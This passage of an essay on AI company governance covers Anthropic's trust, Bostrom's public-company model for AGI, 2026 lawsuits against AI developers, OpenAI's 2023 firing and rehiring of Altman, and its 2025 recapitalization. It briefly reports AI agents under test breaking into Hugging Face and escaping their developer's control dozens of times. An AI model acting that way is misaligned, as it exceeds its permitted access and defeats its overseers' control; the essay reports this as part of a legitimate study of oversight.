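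The founders' share is evidence of a shift of power, but not very strong evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking it equally likely that the company is honestly learning or that its founders want power. They estimate that a company that was honestly learning would give its founders more control 30% of the time, since that is sometimes the right fix, and that a company whose founders wanted power would do it 90% of the time. After seeing the change, they should put the chance of a power shift at 75%. If they think honest learners would do it 60% of the time, because almost any company needs protection when it goes public, the chance of a power shift falls to 60%.

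Some of the other changes reveal even less. A company that sells shares to the public would probably have had to publish the trust agreement whatever its motives, so publishing it is weak evidence of openness. The trust's majority on the board was promised in 2023, so keeping that promise shows good faith but doesn't show that anyone learned anything. The new rule on risk reports is more informative, because it limits the chief executive and came from the company itself.

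Better evidence would come from how the decision was made. Under the original rules, Anthropic could change the trust's rights with the trustees' agreement, or without it by a supermajority vote. The learning explanation would be more plausible if the trustees examined several ways of protecting the company from hostile shareholders and explained why they preferred this one. It would be less plausible if they first saw the plan when it was finished, or if nobody had considered giving the votes to the trust.

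Future revisions will be easier to judge if Anthropic says beforehand what would count as failure. Without such a standard, no result counts as failure, and the company can describe any change as a lesson. The empty board seat would be a good place to start, because the trustees went at least four months without replacing Kreps, and during that time they had elected only half of the sitting directors. Anthropic could give them 60 days to fill a vacancy and bar the board from approving a major release until they do. The founders would lose some freedom, but the rule would fix a fault found during the experiment.

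## The view that outside law matters more than company structure

Even if Anthropic adopted a deadline for filling board seats, hardly anyone outside the company could enforce it. Some people conclude that those who design company structures are working on the wrong problem, because a company's internal rules matter less than the laws that govern it or the power of outsiders to take it to court.

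### Ordinary companies under government rules

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would leave the development of AGI to fairly ordinary companies, let people all over the world buy their shares, and rely on a government to set the safety rules. He thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this model, so adopting it would partly mean resisting proposals to move away from it, such as nationalization.

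His main example is AGI Corp, an imaginary publicly traded American company that could be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation. Private investors, charities and foreign governments would all buy shares, including governments the United States regards as rivals, though a cap might limit each country to 20%. Some shares could carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, and the company might reserve the shares with more votes for its founders and for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Its board would meet more often than most boards and have its own resources for checking on the company.

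The American government could block an unsafe product, or stop work on more advanced models until AGI Corp met its standards. It would also promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. If it wanted only one company to develop AGI, it could restrict competitors' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp could buy those competitors. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

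Marlstone's charter contains several clauses that no court has tested. AGI Corp would depend mostly on property law, which has a much longer record. Wide ownership should help protect the company, because influential people in many countries would lose money if anyone seized it. Rival governments might also feel less need to race against a company they partly owned.

Bostrom lists a dozen things people want from a governance model, including safety, democratic oversight, national security and a fair distribution of benefits, and thinks no structure can fully provide them all. He also asks whether powerful people would agree to adopt a structure and keep supporting it, and whether it would last while AI changed the world around it. He puts a lot of weight on these practical questions because AGI may arrive soon.

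### The comparison with public projects

The alternatives come from three public projects. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the atomic bomb. CERN is a European physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund and run. Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a satellite network, and each member's share of the votes was roughly proportional to how much it invested in and used the network.

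| Model for AGI | Owners | Main drawbacks, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Excludes almost everyone outside one country, may concentrate power, needs massive public funding |
| CERN | Many governments | Slow to set up, hard to keep secure with an international staff, possibly too slow to compete |
| Intelsat | Many governments, as investors | Slow to negotiate, needs public money, lacks private investors who would defend it |

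He sees some advantages in the international projects. A CERN for AGI could be fairer than a national program and more acceptable to the great powers. An Intelsat for AGI might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and its members could avoid American tax on their share of the profits. But none of these projects would prevent competition by itself. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by developing its own network, Intersputnik.

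Bostrom questions whether a government project would represent more people than a company. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so AGI Corp would be slightly less unequal.

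This comparison works better for money than for control. If 1% of AGI Corp's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Anthropic's public offering likewise let many more people own part of the company without letting them outvote its founders. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but his model doesn't require a company to spread the votes.

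### Poor countries, takeovers and broken promises

People in poor countries would own very little of AGI Corp. Bostrom finds this unfortunate but thinks they would probably have even less influence over an American state project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and taxes on the profits could pay for public services in many countries. The shares would help only if somebody bought them, and the governments of the poorest people have the least money to do so.

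A company with the first AGI might also use it to seize power. A partial answer is that AGI Corp and the government would each have something like a veto over dangerous projects, whereas a state program would answer only to the government. Public oversight of a secret program can also be very weak. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

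The holder of a veto can't use it against something they don't know about. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If a company and a government each independently missed a fifth of dangerous projects, only one project in 25 would get past both. But a government that relies on the company for information will tend to miss the same ones. Both may also approve a project that frightens everybody else, such as a new weapon.

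Foreign investors would have to trust the American government to keep its promises, and they have some reason to doubt it. In 1946 the United States cut Britain off from the nuclear technology they had developed together, despite a wartime agreement to keep cooperating. Bostrom suggests reassuring investors with treaties, data centers in several countries, and even a technical lock. For example, nine countries could hold cryptographic keys, and AGI Corp's data centers would need messages from at least four of them to keep running. At least six countries would then have to withhold their messages to shut the data centers down.

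The American government would have to permit this lock, and it probably wouldn't if the country's defense depended on AGI Corp. The government would need enough power to stop the company from doing something dangerous and enough restraint not to take it over. As Bostrom recognizes, the government could always use national security as an excuse to interfere.

Ordinary rulemaking may also be too slow. Bostrom compares the problem to a military campaign, which commanders can't run by issuing regulations. Officials might need to meet with AGI Corp regularly or work inside it, and he expects the outcome to depend heavily on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions. If Marlstone were AGI Corp, Petra would be one of those people. Under his model, it therefore still matters who can fire her, which is a question about company structure.

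### Who can sue over a mission

Bostrom says that if AGI Corp were a PBC, other governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting its mission. Under Delaware's statute, they could do this only as shareholders. In a listed company, a $2 million stake is enough, which a government could easily afford, and a thousand people with $2,000 of shares each could qualify together. Whoever sued would then have to overcome the lenient test that courts apply to directors' decisions.

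Some people care more about who can enforce the rules than about who writes them. They think a mission matters only if an outsider can sue the company for abandoning it. Not For Private Gain relied partly on this idea when it objected that OpenAI's 2024 plan would end oversight by the attorneys general.

| Who can sue | Whom | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| A state attorney general | A charity's directors | Neglecting the charity's purpose |
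| Shareholders with a large enough stake | A PBC's directors | Failing to balance profit with other interests |
| California's attorney general | A company doing business in the state | Unfair business practices or a public nuisance |
| A private party in California that has lost money or property | The company responsible | Unfair business practices |

Only the first two rows concern a company's mission, and neither includes an ordinary member of the public. One reason is that a promise to benefit humanity isn't made to anyone in particular, so a person would struggle to show a court what the company owed them. Another is that if everyone could sue, Marlstone might be sued both for releasing a medical model too early and for keeping it from patients.

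Charity law leaves most enforcement to one official, so when that official is busy or has other priorities, hardly anyone else can act. Public benefit corporation law relies on shareholders, who may have the most to gain from neglecting the mission. A charity could buy enough of Anthropic's shares to be able to sue, but it would face the same lenient test as any other shareholder.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

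Outsiders can also use laws that have nothing to do with a company's mission. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a court to stop the companies from further developing their most advanced models.

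Nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing AGI and having AI systems improve themselves.

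Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits must first show that the companies caused them such a loss. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they claim the threats from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. The case could fail on this point before a judge considers whether the models are dangerous.

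Google's parent is an ordinary corporation, a charity controls OpenAI, and Anthropic has its trust, but the nonprofits make the same basic argument against all three. If a court accepted that argument, the companies' different structures would give them little protection. The shared argument fits the view that outside law matters more than structure, though so far it shows only how the plaintiffs see the companies.

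Much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits quote Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors, filed two days before the complaint, that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

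Bostrom lists disclosure as a drawback of a public offering because competitors might learn a company's secrets. In Anthropic's case, disclosure helped outsiders, who could read about the risks because the company was selling shares. But if courts use such warnings against companies, executives may say less about the dangers when the law allows it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business on 16 November over the July attack. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. OpenAI has said that it is strengthening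 its safeguards and that the July attack did not affect customer data or its products.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by both defendants for each of a million misled users, the penalty would be $5 billion. The order to stop could matter more than either penalty, because a company can pay a fine and continue the same practices.

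Bonta's office also oversees OpenAI's charity and had obtained commitments from the company before its recapitalization, but he based this lawsuit on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not on the charity's duty to its mission. This may simply be the easier case, because a court can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did, but would struggle to decide whether OpenAI had benefited humanity enough.

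Both lawsuits were still at an early stage in December 2026, with no reported ruling in either. Other states had acted earlier. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in November that the request was still pending. Eight more states sued in October, asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

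After Florida made its request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. This is some evidence that legal pressure works, but OpenAI also had to respond to the July attack and might have paused anyway.

### What outside law can and can't replace

The best argument for outside law is that it can bind every competitor at once. In the two-futures example, strict limits on Marlstone's investors did badly among many rivals because money and staff went elsewhere. If a law imposed the same limits on all the rivals, investors would have fewer places to go, and Marlstone's caution would cost it less. OpenAI's spokesperson made a similar point about Florida, saying that policies should apply to the whole industry. That position is convenient for a company facing a lawsuit, but it is also a fair criticism of orders that restrain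 one company while the others carry on. (A law in one country would still leave foreign rivals free.)

Laws against deception and nuisance mainly stop companies from doing harm. They do much less to make a company carry out the rest of a mission to benefit humanity. Suppose Marlstone built a safe and very capable model, described it honestly, and sold it only to ten hedge funds. Its directors would have done little for humanity, but that would not be grounds to sue them for unfair competition. Taxes could spread some of the profits, but whoever controls Marlstone would still decide who may use the model.

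Relying on government also means relying on people who have other goals and may change their minds. The Trump administration declined to pursue large-scale regulation partly because it feared losing ground to China. ABC News reported in November 2026 that President Trump had so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves but was open to more guardrails. Congress had not regulated AI either, but voters had just given control of it to Democrats who stress the need for regulation. Founders who had built their company assuming that federal rules would stay light would have had reason to reconsider after that one election.

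State officials aren't neutral choosers either. Party loyalty alone can't explain the lawsuits against OpenAI, since Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat. But Florida wants outside oversight, California wants OpenAI to stop the practices that led to the July attack, and the nonprofit plaintiffs want development of the most advanced models to stop. Courts in different states could give OpenAI orders that are hard to reconcile.

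A change of government also affects how much Marlstone's own structure matters. Suppose its managers would attempt 100 unsafe releases over many years, and its safety panel would stop half of those that regulators missed. Under a strict government whose regulators caught 80, the panel would stop 10. Under a government whose regulators caught only 10, it would stop 45. These figures assume that the panel doesn't depend on regulators for its information and that nobody abolishes it. If the founders can't predict which government they will get, they have good reason to keep the panel, because it would stop more unsafe releases when regulators caught fewer.

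## Whether a board can use the powers it holds on paper

Marlstone's founders won't learn whether their safety panel's power over releases works until the panel refuses something that Petra and the fund badly want. OpenAI's board faced a test like this in November 2023, when it used one of its strongest powers by firing the chief executive, then agreed four days later to take him back.

### From a charity to a fight over control

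The founders set up the charity in 2015 as a Delaware corporation without shares, as Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose* explains. Altman planned a safeguard much like Marlstone's panel. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, he told Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk answered that the structure didn't seem optimal and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it.

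Less than two years later, the founders agreed that they needed far more money than donors would give. Ilya Sutskever, who became the chief scientist, thought in 2017 that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, told 80,000 Hours that the charity had raised only $130 million by 2019. In the late summer of 2017, Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Greg Brockman tried to design a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it.

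Musk and Altman gave their versions of the dispute in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the jury sided with Altman (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026). Altman testified that Musk wanted complete control and said he wanted it only in the early days, but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). According to Altman, when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to this control if he died, Musk suggested that he might pass it to his children. Musk said that initial control made sense because he was providing almost all the money, and that he would lose it as more investors joined (Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*).

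The emails from 2017 are better evidence than either man's memory, though OpenAI chose which ones to publish on its website. In mid-September Musk proposed a board with four directors appointed by him and three seats for the other founders. The board would then grow to 12 members, or perhaps 16, which would cut his share from 57% to as little as 25%. But a new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept his majority.

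A week later, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they feared he would keep absolute control as the company approached AGI, whatever he intended now. They also admitted that they didn't know how decisions about structure would turn out even over the next month. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that the discussions were over. He left the board in February 2018.

During these talks, Musk wrote that a board of sensible people almost never has a battle in which one vote is pivotal. He also told his co-founders that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Brockman and Sutskever disagreed, because they thought a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual. Six years later, one vote was pivotal when the board fired Altman, and he got his job back because the employees were able to leave.

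### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership and put it under the charity's control. According to OpenAI (2019), investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the partnership's duty to the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk in a text message that the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

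The partnership capped its investors' profits. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the charity would get the other $500 million, but it would get nothing if the stake earned $1 billion or less.

OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with each later investor. According to the post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, apparently meaning the cap for new investors, but Chan Loui believed that Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment. On a $10 billion investment, a cap of nine times allows a return of $90 billion, and a cap of 100 times allows $1 trillion. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much the caps would leave for humanity.

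The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. According to the post, OpenAI had never acknowledged this, so the claim depends on the two news outlets. If the reports are right, four yearly increases would multiply the cap by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, and the $10 million stake could return $2.07 billion. After 20 increases the limit would be about $38 billion. A rising cap would partly answer Weiss's objection that capped investors have little reason to wait for a safer product, because investors could earn more by waiting. But it would also restrict returns less each year, and OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in October 2025.

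In 2019 the board of OpenAI's charity had eight members, three of whom worked for OpenAI. The five outsiders had enough votes to fire Altman by themselves. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner didn't. With only three of the six votes, the outsiders now needed an insider to join them, so the change in membership had weakened the structure without anyone having to rewrite it.

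### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Sutskever supplied the fourth vote. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty, as The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports. He put the evidence in a 52-page memo, which he sent only to the three outside directors. The memo described a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Toner testified that no single incident led to the decision, and that the directors were also concerned about Altman's resistance to oversight.

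On Friday, 17 November, the board fired Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said it fired him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board gave no examples. Altman testified that he warned the directors that announcing the firing in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they told him it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026). Microsoft, the largest investor, had no warning. The board removed Brockman as its chairman but wanted him to stay at the company, and he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports of three more departures.

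Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that by Saturday the company had a plan for taking in OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff (The American Bazaar). McCauley testified that after the firing the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling it an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

On Sunday, talks to bring Altman back failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Late that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

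On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter came out, and the number soon passed 700. Sutskever also signed. He said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

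The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company had collapsed, the sale would almost certainly have fallen through.

On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that the jury in 2026 saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed possible directors. The charity's board was supposed to be independent of investors, but Microsoft, its biggest investor, had a say in who joined it. Altman didn't get his board seat back at first, and an independent review was a condition of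 his return, according to Axios' *Altman*.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale for the review, and its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 and put Altman back on the board. WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately, and that it had fired Altman because of a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had been free to fire him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

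### Formal and real authority

In June 2023, five months before the board fired him, Altman said, "The board can fire me and I think that's important." In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played in court, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that this hadn't quite worked in practice, which he called "its own kind of governance failure". *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) adds that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he clarified that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board.

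Altman was right both times. No court or shareholder overturned the decision to fire him, and the directors had the same legal powers on Tuesday as on Friday. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the three outsiders were a majority of the four remaining directors and could have refused to take Altman back.

Tirole and another economist, Philippe Aghion, describe this kind of gap in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects are worth doing. If the boss learns enough, the boss picks a project. Otherwise the boss approves whatever the subordinate recommends, as long as their interests overlap enough, because picking blindly could be disastrous. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the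 boss keeps formal authority.

Suppose Marlstone's board understands 20% of the issues it faces well enough to form its own opinion, and Petra understands 90% of them. If their knowledge is independent, the board effectively decides 20% of the issues and Petra decides 72%. Nobody knows enough to act on the other 8%. If the board doubled its knowledge to 40%, Petra's share would fall to 54%. But Aghion and Tirole also point out that subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them have less reason to look for good projects.

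This describes OpenAI before the firing fairly well. McCauley testified that the structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She also testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Sutskever's memo gave the directors another source of information, and they soon acted against Altman's wishes.

The model is less helpful for the days that followed, because the subordinate in it can't take the rest of the staff to another company. Hart and Moore's theory fits better, since it treats an owner's power as the power to exclude people from an asset. OpenAI's board could shut Altman and his supporters out of OpenAI, but that was not much of a threat because Microsoft could offer them jobs, computing power and rights to much of the same technology.

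OpenAI's board might sensibly have fired Altman and then rehired him days later without changing its opinion of him. Suppose keeping him would score 4 out of 10 for the mission, firing him would score 7 if the staff stayed, and firing him would score 1 if they all went to Microsoft, where no charity would oversee them. The board should then fire him if it thinks the staff are more than 50% likely to stay. WilmerHale found that the directors didn't expect to destabilize the company, so they presumably thought the chance was well above that. Once 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, the chance was close to zero, and rehiring him was the better option on these scores.

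The employees' threat worked because the directors cared what happened to the company. In their letter, the employees complained that directors had told OpenAI's leaders letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. If a collapse had scored 5 instead of 1, firing Altman would have been the better choice however many people left. Directors who believed a collapse was that acceptable would have been very hard to pressure, but also frightening to work for.

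### Structure, execution or a mistaken decision

People who blame the structure can point out that the directors were part-time and had hardly any staff of their own. Chan Loui notes that the charity reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors put billions into the company below it. If the structure was at fault, a careful board with a strong case would have lost too.

Nadella blamed the way the board handled the firing. He testified that it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned" and that he never got clear answers about the board's reasons. If he is right, the directors could have won by showing employees some of the evidence, speaking to Microsoft first, and having a permanent successor ready.

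The best evidence on whether a better explanation would have saved the board's decision would be the employees' messages from that weekend. If most of them were angry because they had no explanation, publishing parts of the memo might have saved it. If they were mostly worried about their shares or loyal to Altman, publishing wouldn't have helped much. The company could also check whether employees with a lot of shares to sell signed the letter at a higher rate than those with none. Sutskever's case is some evidence that better communication would not have been enough. He knew the evidence better than anyone because he had written the memo, and he still signed the letter once he thought the company might be destroyed.

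The structure also explains some of the poor execution. A board that gets most of its information from the chief executive's staff can't easily investigate the chief executive openly. If the directors had consulted Microsoft or questioned more employees, Altman would probably have found out and had time to organize his supporters. Keeping the plan secret protected the directors' ability to vote but prevented them from building support for the result.

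The directors may also have been wrong about Altman. He told the jury that he wasn't trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct didn't require the board to remove him. Good Morning America reported this as a finding that the removal "wasn't warranted", but conduct that doesn't *require* a board to fire someone may still justify doing so. WilmerHale also reported to directors who had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary. The full report, read with the memo and Altman's answers to it, would be much better evidence about whether the board made a mistake.

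Whether the board was right about Altman matters less to someone designing a structure. Most of the employees who forced the reversal hadn't seen the evidence against him, so they would probably have forced the board to reverse a correct decision too. Most plausibly, the structure left the directors very little room for error, and they made several errors. Seeing another AI company's board fire a popular chief executive after months of preparation would help show how much each contributed. If the staff still forced a reversal, poor execution would be a much less convincing explanation of Altman's return.

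The directors of an ordinary company could have received the same letter, so nonprofit control isn't obviously to blame. The trustees of Anthropic's trust could also receive such a letter if the directors they elect dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff took his side.

OpenAI's new board set up a whistleblower hotline, which should help directors learn things the chief executive doesn't tell them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this increases their real authority, but it doesn't make the staff any less likely to leave with a chief executive they like. Marlstone could prepare for that by choosing a stand-in for Petra and guaranteeing that any planned share sale will go ahead whoever runs the company. It couldn't do much to stop employees from following her to a competitor, at least in California, where the law voids most agreements that would prevent it.

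## Who may rewrite a structure, and whether rewriting serves the mission

Less than a year after the November 2023 crisis, OpenAI's new directors were planning to replace the structure they had inherited. They had some reason to, since it had nearly brought down the company. But they were also deciding how much power a charity would keep over a business that wanted to raise enormous sums. If nobody can get a structure right beforehand, somebody has to revise it, and it matters a great deal who does so and who can block the changes.

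OpenAI published its plan in December 2024. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would become a minority shareholder with staff to fund work in health care, education and science. Press reports put the charity's shares at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. Apart from those shares, the charity would have had no power over the business, and OpenAI hadn't promised that the new company would adopt the charity's mission.

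### The plan that OpenAI withdrew

Some opponents mainly wanted to protect the charity's money. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* announced a petition in which more than 50 organizations valued those assets at up to $300 billion. EyesOnOpenAI, which the Economic Security Project describes as a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, wanted an independent charity to take over the assets. According to LAist, the precedent was Blue Cross of California, a formerly nonprofit health insurer.

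Not For Private Gain gave more weight to control. An independent foundation with $300 billion could do a great deal of good, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the central part of its plan and said the charity would stay in control. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, credited conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI didn't concede that the law required the change. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it was complying fully with its legal obligations.

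OpenAI's directors, who had a duty to the mission, had proposed giving up most of the power they had to protect it, and outsiders persuaded them not to. The outsiders could do this only because the founders had set OpenAI up as a charity in 2015. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The founders hadn't foreseen what their company would become, but they had chosen a legal form that gave someone outside it a reason and a right to object.

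### Why OpenAI dropped the profit cap

The charity kept its control, but OpenAI still dropped the cap on investors' profits. In his letter to employees, which the company published with the announcement, Sam Altman wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did, because there were now many good AGI companies.

This is fairly good evidence against planning everything in advance. OpenAI had chosen a rule for a future that didn't arrive, much like Marlstone's founders in the two-futures example. By 2025 the rivals plainly existed, so Altman wasn't inventing the change.

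It is a weaker argument for removing the cap, because a high cap costs investors little unless the company becomes extraordinarily profitable. Suppose a $10 million stake, capped at $1 billion, would otherwise be worth $300 million if OpenAI had many rivals and $5 billion if it dominated. The cap would take nothing in the first case and send $4 billion to the charity in the second. If the chance of dominance falls from 40% to 5%, the cap's expected cost to the investor falls from $1.6 billion to $200 million. Investors therefore had less reason to mind the cap as dominance became less likely, while the public would still need it if OpenAI came to dominate after all.

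Single-digit caps, like the one Altman mentioned in 2021, are harder to defend, because a company with many rivals can still grow ninefold. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $852 billion in March 2026. New investment accounts for part of the increase, but a cap of nine times might soon have started to limit investors' returns.

Altman also gave a more ordinary reason. He told Fortune (2025) that demand for AI had been much greater than expected, and that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies and do "other normal things". This reason probably explains more than the change of forecast, because OpenAI could have responded to the forecast alone by raising the lower caps, or by applying them only if it came to dominate the industry.

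### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the next day that her office would not object to the recapitalization. To see how the terms work, suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that has passed all its tests but still worries the charity's Safety and Security Committee.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can demand changes to a release or stop it, even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The business must sign a contract giving the committee the right to approve the business's safety and security decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the charity's board. He is not on the business's board but may attend all its meetings.

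If the business's directors take up the question, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If they try to release the model anyway, the charity can replace them. If the charity's directors do nothing because they want the revenue, the attorneys general can take them to court.

All of this depends on what counts as a safety or security decision. Neither the agreement nor Delaware's announcement defines the term, and a September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers was still unpublished two years later. Stopping a model that might help someone build a weapon would surely qualify, but lobbying against a safety law might not. In that case, the directors could weigh the mission against profit, as in any other PBC.

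Under the agreement, the business needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets, or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. The charity must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or a serious reduction in its own rights. The office can hire experts to review the proposal at the charity's expense.

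The charity's directors can give up control by voting to surrender the special shares that carry it. Bonta and Jennings are entitled to notice but have no veto, so one of them would have to persuade a judge to stop the directors. OpenAI can't get rid of the notice period by itself, though, because neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

Shareholders can influence the structure in a more limited way, by removing directors of the business. This takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, started with 26% of the shares. If every share voted and the Foundation objected, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining votes to remove a director. That protection will weaken if the Foundation sells shares or the company issues many more.

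### What the public gained and lost

Not For Private Gain compared the result with both the earlier structure and the first plan. Its main findings were these:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Charity's power over the business | Full control of management | Only its votes as a shareholder | Appoints directors, can remove them, can stop releases |
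| Attorneys general can oversee | The business, through the charity | Almost nothing in the business | The charity's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Charity governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | Only through the powers above |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many.

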